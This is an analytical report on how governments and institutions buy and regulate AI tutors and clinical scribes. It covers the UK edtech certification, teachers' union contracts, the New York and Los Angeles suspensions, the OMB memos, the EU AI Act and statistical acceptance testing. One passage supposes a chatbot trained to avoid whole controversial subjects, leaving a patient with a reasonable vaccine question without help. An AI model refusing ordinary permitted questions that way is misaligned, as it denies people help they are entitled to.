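The UK government earlier rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have set standards for classroom technology, and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certifying AI tools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. It began that consultation on 10 November 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself and could make participation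 a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special needs, and the systems that hold schools' records, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

Schools will be able to rely more on a certificate if the department tests products than if it only reads what suppliers send, as the NHS does for its registry of AI scribes.

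The certificate would focus on safety, so schools will need other evidence that a product helps pupils learn. The department has two projects for this, the EdTech Testbed, which tries out products, and the EdTech Evidence Board. A minister cited both in an answer to parliament in February 2026 but gave no results from either (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). She also promised that the AI tutors the government is helping to develop would be rigorously tested for safety, quality and effectiveness before schools could use them. The Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* form required companies applying for the testbed's pilot to summarise any existing evidence of their tool's impact. A trial in schools should give a buyer more information than that summary, provided the department also publishes disappointing results.

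Ministers have not been entirely consistent about AI in classrooms. A week after the consultation opened, Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He was answering a question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots", so he may have meant general chatbots rather than tutors built for schools, and a school would need to know which before deciding what to buy.

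### A contract written by a teachers' union

The National Academy for AI Instruction, a New York training centre for teachers, drew up a contract called the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, runs the academy. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," AFT president Randi Weingarten said in September 2026.

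Microsoft signed the agreement first, on 7 September. The American Federation of Teachers announced in November that Anthropic had joined (*AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement*, 2026). Weingarten told Fortune (2026) in September that OpenAI had also "expressed willingness", but OpenAI has not announced that it has signed. All three companies fund the academy through a five-year partnership worth $23 million, according to Sparks (*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, 2026).

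The central rule of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is that a supplier may not use what pupils and staff type, upload or generate to train, test or improve an AI model. The ban applies even if names are removed from the data. It also covers data the supplier collected before signing the contract, and it continues after the contract ends. If the academy asks, a senior officer of the supplier must confirm in writing each year that the company has complied.

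The one exception is for safety and security. Suppose a pupil tells an AI tutor that an adult she met online wants her to keep their conversations secret. The supplier may use her messages to detect grooming and to improve the software that detects it, but not to make the tutor better at explaining algebra. It must use as little data as it can, delete or anonymise the data when the work is done, and be able to prove that the exception applied.

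The exception is reasonable, because a filter that has not been trained on real conversations may miss the way children write. But it is hard to police, because a supplier may build its safety functions into the same model that runs the rest of the product, and an outsider could then hardly tell from the product's behaviour whether the data had been misused. The contract requires the supplier to keep records that an auditor can inspect, but this protection works only if someone asks for them.

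Suppliers have more freedom with telemetry, the technical data about how people use a product, once they have removed anything that could reasonably identify a person. They may then use it to improve products, but not to train generative models. Sparks warns that details can identify a child even without a name. In her example, a pupil's essay mentions a family fight on holiday in Maine, and a teacher separately asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip there. Someone who saw both could work out who the child was.

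### Which products and schools the contract covers

The contract covers generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose software, such as office, communication and search tools, even if a school pays for it. The contract might therefore protect a pupil who uses a reading tutor but not one who uses an ordinary AI assistant to write up homework. The National Academy for AI Instruction used the same definition in Anthropic's copy of the contract. A district that wants the same rules for general-purpose software has to negotiate them itself.

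For Anthropic, the agreement applies to Claude for Teachers, a version of its chatbot offered free to American schoolteachers since July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* says the product is for educators only, so rules about how a chatbot treats a child have little effect on it for now. The data rules matter more, because teachers may upload pupils' work. Sparks reports that in August Anthropic warned teachers that doing so without their district's approval might break the federal law on pupils' records.

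Any American school district can ask a supplier that has signed the agreement for the same protections, as Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* confirms. The supplier must set up a simple process for these requests within 90 days of the agreement taking effect, and can add the protections to the district's existing contract. Anthropic's version applies automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). Automatic coverage helps small districts that have no lawyer and might miss the offer.

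Small districts get terms they could seldom have won alone, some of which address problems from earlier purchases. A supplier must report a suspected data breach within 72 hours and let districts export their data for free. Before switching on a feature that collects new data or acts on a user's behalf, it must tell the district and let staff control the settings. It may not offer pupils a "companion" designed to encourage emotional attachment.

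The contract restricts the monitoring of pupils more than England's standards do. It prohibits behavioural tracking and long-term profiles unless the district approves them in writing, whereas England expects a product to report how long each pupil uses it and how often they ask for answers. A supplier selling the same AI tutor in both countries would probably need to make these reports optional.

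### What happens if a supplier breaks the contract

A district that has adopted the terms can end its contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also seek damages, but only those available under its own agreement or the law. The standard sets no fixed sum, so a cap in the district's existing contract, such as one year's fees, may still apply.

The academy can expel a supplier and announce it publicly. Under the version Microsoft signed, it must first discuss the problem, allow a reasonable time to fix it and take any disagreement to senior staff on both sides. The academy, the union or a district can go to court sooner to stop ongoing harm. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a supplier can leave with 60 days' notice. A supplier that leaves is still bound by any terms a district has already written into its own contract, so districts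 have good reason to adopt them promptly.

Enforcement could suffer because the suppliers help to fund the academy. Even so, the union called in May 2026 for a ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary schools. The president of its New York affiliate, which also announced the Anthropic agreement, supports the city's suspension.

The contract is weaker on testing than on data. Suppliers must have independent certificates for security, privacy and AI management, or give a date by which they will obtain them. Microsoft aims to have its AI management certificate by the end of 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year agreement. That certificate will cover how the company manages AI, but not whether an AI tutor gives a distressed child good advice. Suppliers must also pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how well their products work for different groups of pupils, but only the academy and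 the union can enforce this requirement. Suppliers do not have to show that their products help pupils learn.

### Policies that ask for evidence first

Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy* is a model policy for school boards, written with the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute. It would require districts to have independent evidence that an AI product meets strict standards of safety, privacy and effectiveness before pupils use it. The supporters' strongest practical argument for requiring this evidence first is that a district will find it hard to remove a product once it has built its lessons and records around it.

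The Federation of American Scientists would set stricter requirements for riskier systems. Its memo on school guardrails calls for impact assessments that set out who a high-risk system might harm and how. The Federation also wants states to give districts technical help and hold vendors to account. As an example of what can go wrong, the memo cites an AI security camera at a school in Baltimore County that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

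Guidance from the states asks for less. The Pennsylvania and Virginia documents described earlier both leave the buyer to do the work.

A strict rule requiring independent evidence could prevent anyone from producing that evidence. Researchers can test an AI tutor's safety with invented conversations, but they can't find out whether it improves pupils' algebra until some pupils have used it. The rule therefore needs an exception for supervised trials. The trials also need outside funding, because Microsoft could afford a randomised trial far more easily than a company with ten employees. Germany lets manufacturers of health apps charge insurers during the trial. A school district could offer something more modest, such as a few classrooms and a promise to consider the results.

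A strict rule can delay a good product that would have helped pupils, but without one, pupils can spend a year with a bad product. How strict the rule should be depends on what the product does. A district could reasonably ask for a trial of a chatbot that teaches six-year-olds on its own, but accept a short pilot for a tool that suggests quiz questions to teachers.

### Why New York and Los Angeles said no

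On 2 September 2026, New York City announced that pupils from its programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade may not use generative AI in school during the 2026–27 school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The suspension covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. Companion chatbots are banned for pupils of every age. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities who need assistive technology, pupils learning English, and courses that prepare pupils for careers.

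Up to 50,000 high-school pupils can take part in five pilots, always with a trained teacher supervising. The city has capped use of each tool, with limits of 15 minutes a week for Quill, which supports close reading, and 20 minutes for Edia, which coaches pupils through maths problems.

Los Angeles confirmed a broader restriction the same day. K-12 Dive reports that the district closed generative AI platforms to all its pupils for the school year. Previously, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on responsible use.

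Both districts acted as customers, so neither had to prove a case against any product. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that young children need teachers and classmates and should work through difficult problems themselves. Los Angeles said it needed time to review safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. Its experience with AllHere had given it more reason than most to be wary.

A refusal this broad treats careful suppliers the same as careless ones. It will encourage suppliers to improve only if they know what would persuade the district to buy again. New York has begun to explain how it will decide. It will review all the technology in its schools, looking at suppliers' safety and transparency, evidence of learning, earlier research and users' opinions, and will bar any tool it does not consider essential to learning. A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and experts will study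 the suspension and the pilots, then recommend what to do in later years. The city has not said how much evidence would be enough. In Los Angeles, a committee will send recommendations to the school board by the end of the school year.

Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, told Sparks that trained teachers should examine the tools before anyone considers lifting the suspension. This would help to find poor explanations and unsuitable content, but teachers alone could not discover where a product sends its data.

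### The evidence each side cites

Supporters of the suspensions say that suppliers have not shown their products to be safe or useful. The campaigners behind the Student-First policy cite a Brookings Institution report that concluded the risks of AI in education currently outweigh the benefits. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* mentions research linking AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking. It also cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said pupils mostly use AI to avoid work, and 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to develop. The poll measured teachers' beliefs rather than pupils' learning. Much of what teachers have noticed may be due to ordinary chatbots that pupils use at home, which neither district can block.

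Opponents say that some personalised AI tutors have improved learning, and that a broad ban removes good tools along with bad ones. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that AI has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York's exceptions partly address her concern. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, welcomed the city's caution but wants it to give high-school pupils more than an hour a week with AI tools that prepare them for work.

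*Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that a Stanford University review of AI tutoring found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors, and much less convincing ones where pupils worked with AI alone. In two of the review's randomised trials, 40% to 47% of pupils never opened the AI platform. Those who did used it for an average of two to five minutes a week.

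Low use weakens the claims both for and against AI tutors. A tutor can't do much for pupils who don't open it, and a district that paid $10 each for 10,000 pupils would be paying about $18 per user if 45% never used the tutor. A pupil who spends three minutes a week with a school's AI tutor is also unlikely to lose the ability to think because of it. The finding on human tutors suggests that districts should look first at products that help a teacher or tutor, and New York still allows teachers to use those.

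Suspensions are also difficult to enforce. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can appear when pupils search on school laptops, according to Axios, so staff have to find and switch off AI inside software the school already has. But the suspensions may influence other buyers. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year suspension. Suppliers that lost three of the country's biggest customers would have a strong reason to produce better evidence.

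New York's pilots could supply some of this evidence. At 15 minutes a week, a pupil would use Quill for about nine hours over a 36-week school year, which is not much but is more than users averaged in those two trials. If the city chose the classes at random and gave the other classes the same reading test, it could learn whether those nine hours made a difference. The results would also help Los Angeles, where a committee has to advise the board while the district's own pupils are not using these tools.

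## What do national AI purchasing rules say, and do they reach schools and hospitals?

New York and Los Angeles could suspend AI only in their own schools. National governments have also written rules for buying AI, mostly for their own departments. The main American rules bind federal agencies but not school districts or most hospitals. The European Union's AI Act applies to schools and hospitals, but the parts that matter most to them do not take effect until December 2027.

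### What American federal agencies must ask for

The main federal rules are in a memo known as M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. The memo covers tenders that agencies have issued since 30 September 2025, and older contracts that they have extended since then. Some of its rules are compulsory and others are only advice:

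| Subject | What agencies must do | What OMB only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before the award | Test the products on offer, as far as practicable | Ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use |
| Testing during the contract | Secure the right to evaluate the product regularly | Do so every three or six months, for example |
| Data | Permanently ban vendors from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without its consent | Share good contract wording with other agencies |
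| Vendor lock-in | Include terms that make it affordable to change supplier | Favour bidders with clear prices and open data formats |
| New versions | No specific rule | Require a new version to meet the performance standard before release, or a return to the old one if it fails |
| New AI features | No specific rule | Consider requiring notice before the vendor adds them |
| Payment by results | No specific rule | Use incentives tied to measured performance |

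The testing rules address a weakness in Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, where vendors ran the test recordings themselves. M-25-22 requires an agency that evaluates a product independently to choose its own test data. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as close as possible to what the product will process in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, could therefore test scribes on consultations that no vendor has heard. OMB also lets vendors run the tests themselves, but the agency must then watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

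The rules on lock-in protect an agency's ability to leave an unsafe product. The agency gets its records back in a usable format and might also secure the rights to any code the vendor writes for it. When the agency decides not to renew a contract, OMB advises it to start the transfer straight away.

The biggest gap concerns model updates. An agency would have the right to test a new model, but if it tests only every six months, a faulty update could be in use for most of that time. The White House (2025) presented M-25-22 partly as a way to speed up AI adoption, which it said bureaucracy and outdated purchasing had slowed. That may explain why OMB let each agency decide whether to set requirements that could delay a release.

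M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. A school district that copies the rules should be careful with this exception, since San Diego's grading tool also came as a small part of a larger purchase.

OMB sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses of AI, where the AI will be the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, including their health or access to education. An agency must consider early on whether a purchase is likely to involve such a use. If so, the agency must tell vendors what information it will need from them, for example to complete an impact assessment.

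### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

In December 2025 OMB issued a second memo, M-26-04, under the title OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out an executive order that President Trump signed that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles":

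- Truth-seeking. A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. A model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

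Every new tender for a language model must include terms on these principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They must also ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what the model is and isn't for
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as the training, known risks and test scores
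- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to send the vendor complaints about biased or untrue answers

A large developer probably has most of these already, and none of them has to include a test of neutrality. Agencies can ask for more when they think the use calls for it, such as the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, a list of what its filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

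OMB also acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers or inside other software, and that the seller may know little about the model. Schools have the same problem when they buy a tutor that an edtech company built on another firm's model.

Agencies should write the requirements into the contract as conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

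### How the Energy Department wrote its clause

OMB left agencies to write their own contract wording. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting staff, includes a complete clause.

The Energy Department's clause is stricter on neutrality than OMB's principle. OMB's rule for developers covers bias they build in intentionally. The department's clause bars default answers that systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint, so a vendor could breach it without intending any bias.

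The vendor must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. These are requests that differ only in political direction. A tester might ask a chatbot for a letter urging a senator to support a bill, then for one urging the senator to oppose it. If the chatbot refused 30 of 200 requests from one side and 4 of the 200 matching requests from the other, the department would have good reason to investigate.

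Much of the clause would be useful to a buyer with no interest in politics. The vendor must document where the system is unreliable, check every year that it still complies, and fix repeated inaccuracies at its own expense. It must also give written notice before making any material change to the model, its training data or its safety policies that is likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the model's answers. This makes one of OMB's suggestions in M-25-22 mandatory.

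Under the clause, if a vendor fails to comply, the department sends a written notice and sets a period for the vendor to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, stop using particular functions, record the failure in the company's performance evaluations, or end the contract. A hospital could use the same steps with an AI scribe, which would let it act on a problem without cancelling the whole service.

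The department does not apply the clause to its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. It said it would issue further guidance because the rules are hard to apply to research.

### The GSA's clause of October 2026

The GSA, which set the car safety standards of the 1960s, published a draft AI clause in March 2026 and a revision in June after industry complaints. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revision applied only where a language model processes government data, but made the duties in those cases far more detailed and enforceable.

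The GSA issued its policy around the start of October, before formal rulemaking and with some changes that commenters had requested (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date it took effect. Some commenters were relieved to have a settled text but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

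### Which schools and hospitals the federal rules cover

The VA is a federal department, so both OMB memos apply when it buys AI for its hospitals. Federal agencies also run some schools, including those for military families. But neither memo binds school districts, which answer to states and local voters, or most American hospitals, which belong to charities, companies, or state and local governments.

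Many of these schools and hospitals receive federal money, but the memos attach no conditions to it. The government could add conditions if it had the legal authority, as it did with the payments for certified health records software.

The memos could still help other buyers if vendors offer everyone the terms they give the VA, such as notice of model updates. This is more likely with AI scribes than with AI tutors, which few federal agencies need. A school district can also copy the Energy Department's clause.

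OMB told the GSA to build an online library of AI purchasing tools, which could include standard clauses and the prices that agencies had negotiated. It limited access to the executive branch, so a school district negotiating with the same vendor can't use the library to check what the government paid.

Districts can buy some technology through the GSA's framework agreements. Those that do should ask whether the GSA's AI clause protects their pupils' data or only the federal government's.

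### Europe regulates the use as well as the purchase

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and their use, so it applies to schools and hospitals however they obtained the software. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* lists four such uses in education: deciding on admission to a school or course, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

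The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* show where the boundaries lie:

| Product | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that marks tests counting towards a final grade | Yes |
| A learning assistant whose reports help the teacher decide grades | Yes |
| Software that places new pupils in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Yes |
| A learning companion for pupils with dyslexia, autism or ADHD that informs teaching but not grades | No |
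| A pronunciation tool that gives feedback only to the pupil | No |
| A plagiarism checker for homework | No |
| Software that watches for bullying in corridors and the cafeteria | No, unless it identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data |

The list focuses mainly on decisions that affect a pupil's educational future. It leaves out an AI tutor that chats with a lonely 12-year-old every evening but has no influence on grades or placement, even though the tutor's advice could do serious harm. England's standards for school AI cover that danger more directly, but they are only guidance.

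A school can also change a product's legal status by how it uses the product. If a vendor sells an AI tutor for practice only and the school starts counting its scores towards final grades, the school could legally become the "provider" under Article 25 of the Act and take on duties meant for the manufacturer. The original vendor would normally have to help by supplying documents and access for testing. But an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the vendor owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A school should check for such a statement before using a tutor for a new purpose.

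In health care, the listed high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public health services, sorting emergency calls, and ranking patients in an emergency department. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check the product. An AI scribe that only summarises consultations is not on the list, so its status depends mainly on whether it counts as a medical device.

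### The assessment that public bodies must carry out

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. A school planning to use software to sort pupils into maths groups would have to record:

- how it will use the software, in line with the vendor's stated purpose
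- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the software could affect
- what harm it could do to them
- how staff will supervise it
- what the school will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

A useful assessment would name a specific risk. For instance, a pupil who has recently arrived in the country may be good at maths but misread a problem written in an unfamiliar language. The school could then require a teacher to review every low placement of such a pupil.

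The school must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for permission. It can reuse an assessment from a similar case, or one by the vendor. That saves work but could lead schools to just copy each other's forms. The 2026 amendment also lets a school refer to or include relevant parts of the privacy assessment that data protection law already requires.

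The Act sets the deadline at first use, but a buyer should start before the tender. The school can then require a fix for the language problem in the specification, rather than discover the problem after signing the contract, when it may have to pay the vendor to fix it.

The duty does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would need an assessment for software that ranks emergency patients, but not for a diagnostic tool that reads X-rays.

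### Why the strictest European rules have not started

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline. The European Union gave as its reason that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the delay gives companies more time but does not much reduce the work required of them. These are the dates now in force:

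| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's bans, including on AI that infers pupils' emotions at school from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as grading and emergency triage, and the rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
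| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were already on sale when the rules began, until the vendor significantly changes their design. A vendor that first sold a grading system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the rules, but only until August 2030 if the system was intended for public authorities. A school that buys AI in 2029 should therefore ask whether the product already meets the rules. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption sooner, but the vendor and the school could disagree about whether an update was significant.

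### Model clauses in Europe, Britain and Chile

European buyers can write similar duties into contracts before 2027 by using the European Commission's model clauses, which it updated in March 2025. The full version follows the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The light version has fewer formal duties and would suit the tutor that chats with a 12-year-old, though the buyer would need to add its own terms on distress and harmful advice.

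The clauses are voluntary. Buyers attach them to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover matters such as price and liability. Buyers also have to fill in details such as how accurate the system must be, and a hospital that leaves those details vague will have little to enforce.

Britain relies on guidance. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, advise public bodies to assemble a team with varied expertise, examine their data before they start, assess the likely effects on people, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. A policy note from February 2025 suggests questions that buyers can ask about whether bidders used AI to write their bids. The note is aimed at central government departments and their agencies, so schools can choose whether to use it. Neither document sets a minimum safety standard for products.

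Chile has gone further in turning principles into tender documents. ChileCompra, the national purchasing agency, worked with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez on standard bidding terms for AI and data science projects, covering issues such as privacy, transparency and discrimination. Public bodies can start from these terms instead of writing their own, which helps most when they have no AI specialist. Groups of American local governments have produced shared templates for the same reason.

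### What should governments use this power for?

Supporters of M-26-04 argue that when a government buys a chatbot to answer veterans' questions about their benefits, it is entitled, like any customer, to correct answers. Because taxpayers of every party pay for the chatbot, they can also expect it not to take sides. A school could want the same from an AI tutor that teaches pupils about elections.

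Critics say the neutrality principle is vague and political. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in the GSA's revised draft and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. OMB left out the example when it restated the principle, but the order's title still shows which bias the president had in mind.

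Truthfulness is easier for a buyer to test than neutrality. An agency can ask a model questions with known answers and count the mistakes, and such tests would be as useful to a hospital or a school as to a federal department. Prompt pairs can reveal some political bias, but equal treatment is not always correct. For example, a truthful model should give very different replies when asked to explain why the measles vaccine works and then why it doesn't. OMB sets no pass mark for neutrality and does not explain how to settle such cases, so much depends on the official who manages the contract.

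That discretion could make products worse. A vendor that fears losing a contract over one controversial answer may train its chatbot to avoid the whole subject. A patient with a reasonable question about vaccines, for example, might then get no help. The Energy Department's clause reduces this risk by giving the vendor notice and time to correct a problem, though it doesn't make neutrality any easier to define.

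Political conditions may also be short-lived. M-25-22 replaced a memo from the previous administration, and a later president could replace M-26-04 before it lapses. Vendors have less reason to redesign a product for a rule that may not outlast the contract.

A government can also use its buying power to press for fewer safeguards. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, while the company sought assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two rules. A federal judge found one designation unlawful in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the other in September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a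 supply chain risk*, 2026).

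## How can a requirement be written so that a vendor can be held to it?

A hospital or school can copy a sensible government rule into its contract and still be unable to enforce it, because most such rules leave the details to the buyer. Suppose a hospital's contract requires an AI scribe to be "safe and accurate", and a doctor complains after finding a wrong dose in a note. The vendor replies that the scribe is accurate overall, that doctors should check its notes, and that every product makes mistakes, and nothing in the contract settles the dispute.

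### From "safe and accurate" to a test

Markham (2026), in *Procuring Trust*, a law firm's guide for public bodies, recommends that the buyer first write one page on what the tool is for, what it will influence and, where relevant, how much error is acceptable. For the scribe, the hospital could turn that page into a requirement with six parts:

| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient gets the wrong treatment because a note contains the wrong drug, dose or allergy |
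| Test cases | 300 recorded consultations that the vendor has never heard, each mentioning a drug or an allergy |
| Who runs the test | Hospital staff, on the hospital's own computers. Two pharmacists mark each note separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Pass mark | No wrong drug, dose or allergy in any of the 300 notes |
| Groups | Separate results for patients with strong accents, patients using an interpreter and patients with speech impairments |
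| Consequence | The hospital does not accept or pay for the scribe. The vendor may fix it and try once more, with new recordings |

The contract has to name a narrow harm because people count errors differently. In the audit of 356 scribe notes described earlier, doctors judged 94.7% free of significant errors, according to Medical Economics (2026), whereas *One note in three* found serious problems in about a third of notes. The two studies used different scribes and methods, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counted as serious and how thoroughly it checked. If a contract limited "significant errors" to 10% of notes, the same scribe might pass with one set of reviewers and fail with another. A limit on wrong doses would be easier to enforce, because two pharmacists will seldom disagree about whether a note gives the right dose.

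At least one product also has to be able to meet the pass mark. If the hospital asks vendors for their error rates before the tender and learns that none could pass, it can set a lower standard and add a safeguard, such as requiring doctors to confirm each drug separately. This is better than keeping a strict number in the contract and not enforcing it.

The limit on second attempts matters because a bad product sometimes passes by chance. A scribe that makes a drug error in 1% of consultations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 14%.

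### How many test cases are enough?

That 5% chance is the basis of a useful rule. If a product makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that one case is free of error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all free of error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The buyer wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean result would be very lucky, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

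(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. For smaller tests, the buyer can solve the equation exactly, as in the first two rows here:

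| Cases with no serious error | The true error rate could still be as high as | Marking time, at 10 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | Under 2 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50,000 hours |

A vendor's demonstration usually belongs in the top two rows. Ontario's test used two recordings, so a scribe that handled both perfectly might still have made serious errors in most consultations. A demonstration is even weaker evidence when the vendor chooses the examples.

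The bottom row concerns a real claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general called its figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive, and signed an agreement that involved no payment. To support such a rate by this method, the company would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. A hospital that hears a claim like this should ask how many summaries were checked, who checked them and how.

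The rule works only if the cases are independent and resemble ordinary use. Running thirty scripts ten times each shows whether the product gives consistent answers, but it does not provide 300 independent cases. Deliberately difficult cases are good for finding faults, but they exaggerate the error rate that patients would experience. A product that makes no errors in testing may still make some during a year of use. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that after *n* patients with no bad reaction, three reactions among the next *n* would be quite possible.

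A test that allows no errors can also fail a good product. A scribe with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the hospital's limit, would fail a 300-case test about a quarter of the time. The hospital can reduce this risk by using more cases and allowing a few errors. If it allows one error, it needs about 475 cases to show a rate below 1%, and the good scribe would pass 92% of the time. If it allows three, it needs about 775 cases, and the good scribe would pass 99% of the time. A scribe with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing either test.

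Few hospitals can spare 500 hours to mark 3,000 notes before buying. A hospital can spread the work by checking a random 50 notes a month once the scribe is in use, which gives 300 in six months. But a model update restarts the count, because the earlier notes came from a different version. If the vendor changes the model every two months, the hospital will never have more than 100 notes from one version, and it can show at best that the rate is below 3%.

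### Results for each group

An overall error rate can hide poor results for one hospital or one group of patients. If an AI scribe makes three serious errors in 300 consultations, all among the 30 patients with a particular accent, its overall rate is 1% but the rate for that group is 10%.

Even a perfect result leaves much uncertainty about a small group. If the hospital divides 300 clean cases equally among ten accents, the upper bound for each accent is 10%. It would need 1,500 clean cases to show a rate below 1% for each of five groups. A buyer that can't test that many should choose the groups most likely to have trouble and accept a looser limit for each, such as 3%, which takes 100 clean cases per group. The same applies to an AI tutor's results for different ages.

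Research on accents shows how a small test can mislead. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe in simulated consultations and found no statistically significant difference in errors between accents. The test covered 70 consultations, according to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade summary. That is roughly five for each accented voice in each role. A test that small could detect only a very large difference, so a vendor that cites it as proof that accents don't matter is claiming too much. *Accents Still Confuse AI*, which measured how well two speech recognition programs transcribed clinical texts, did find more errors with non-native speakers.

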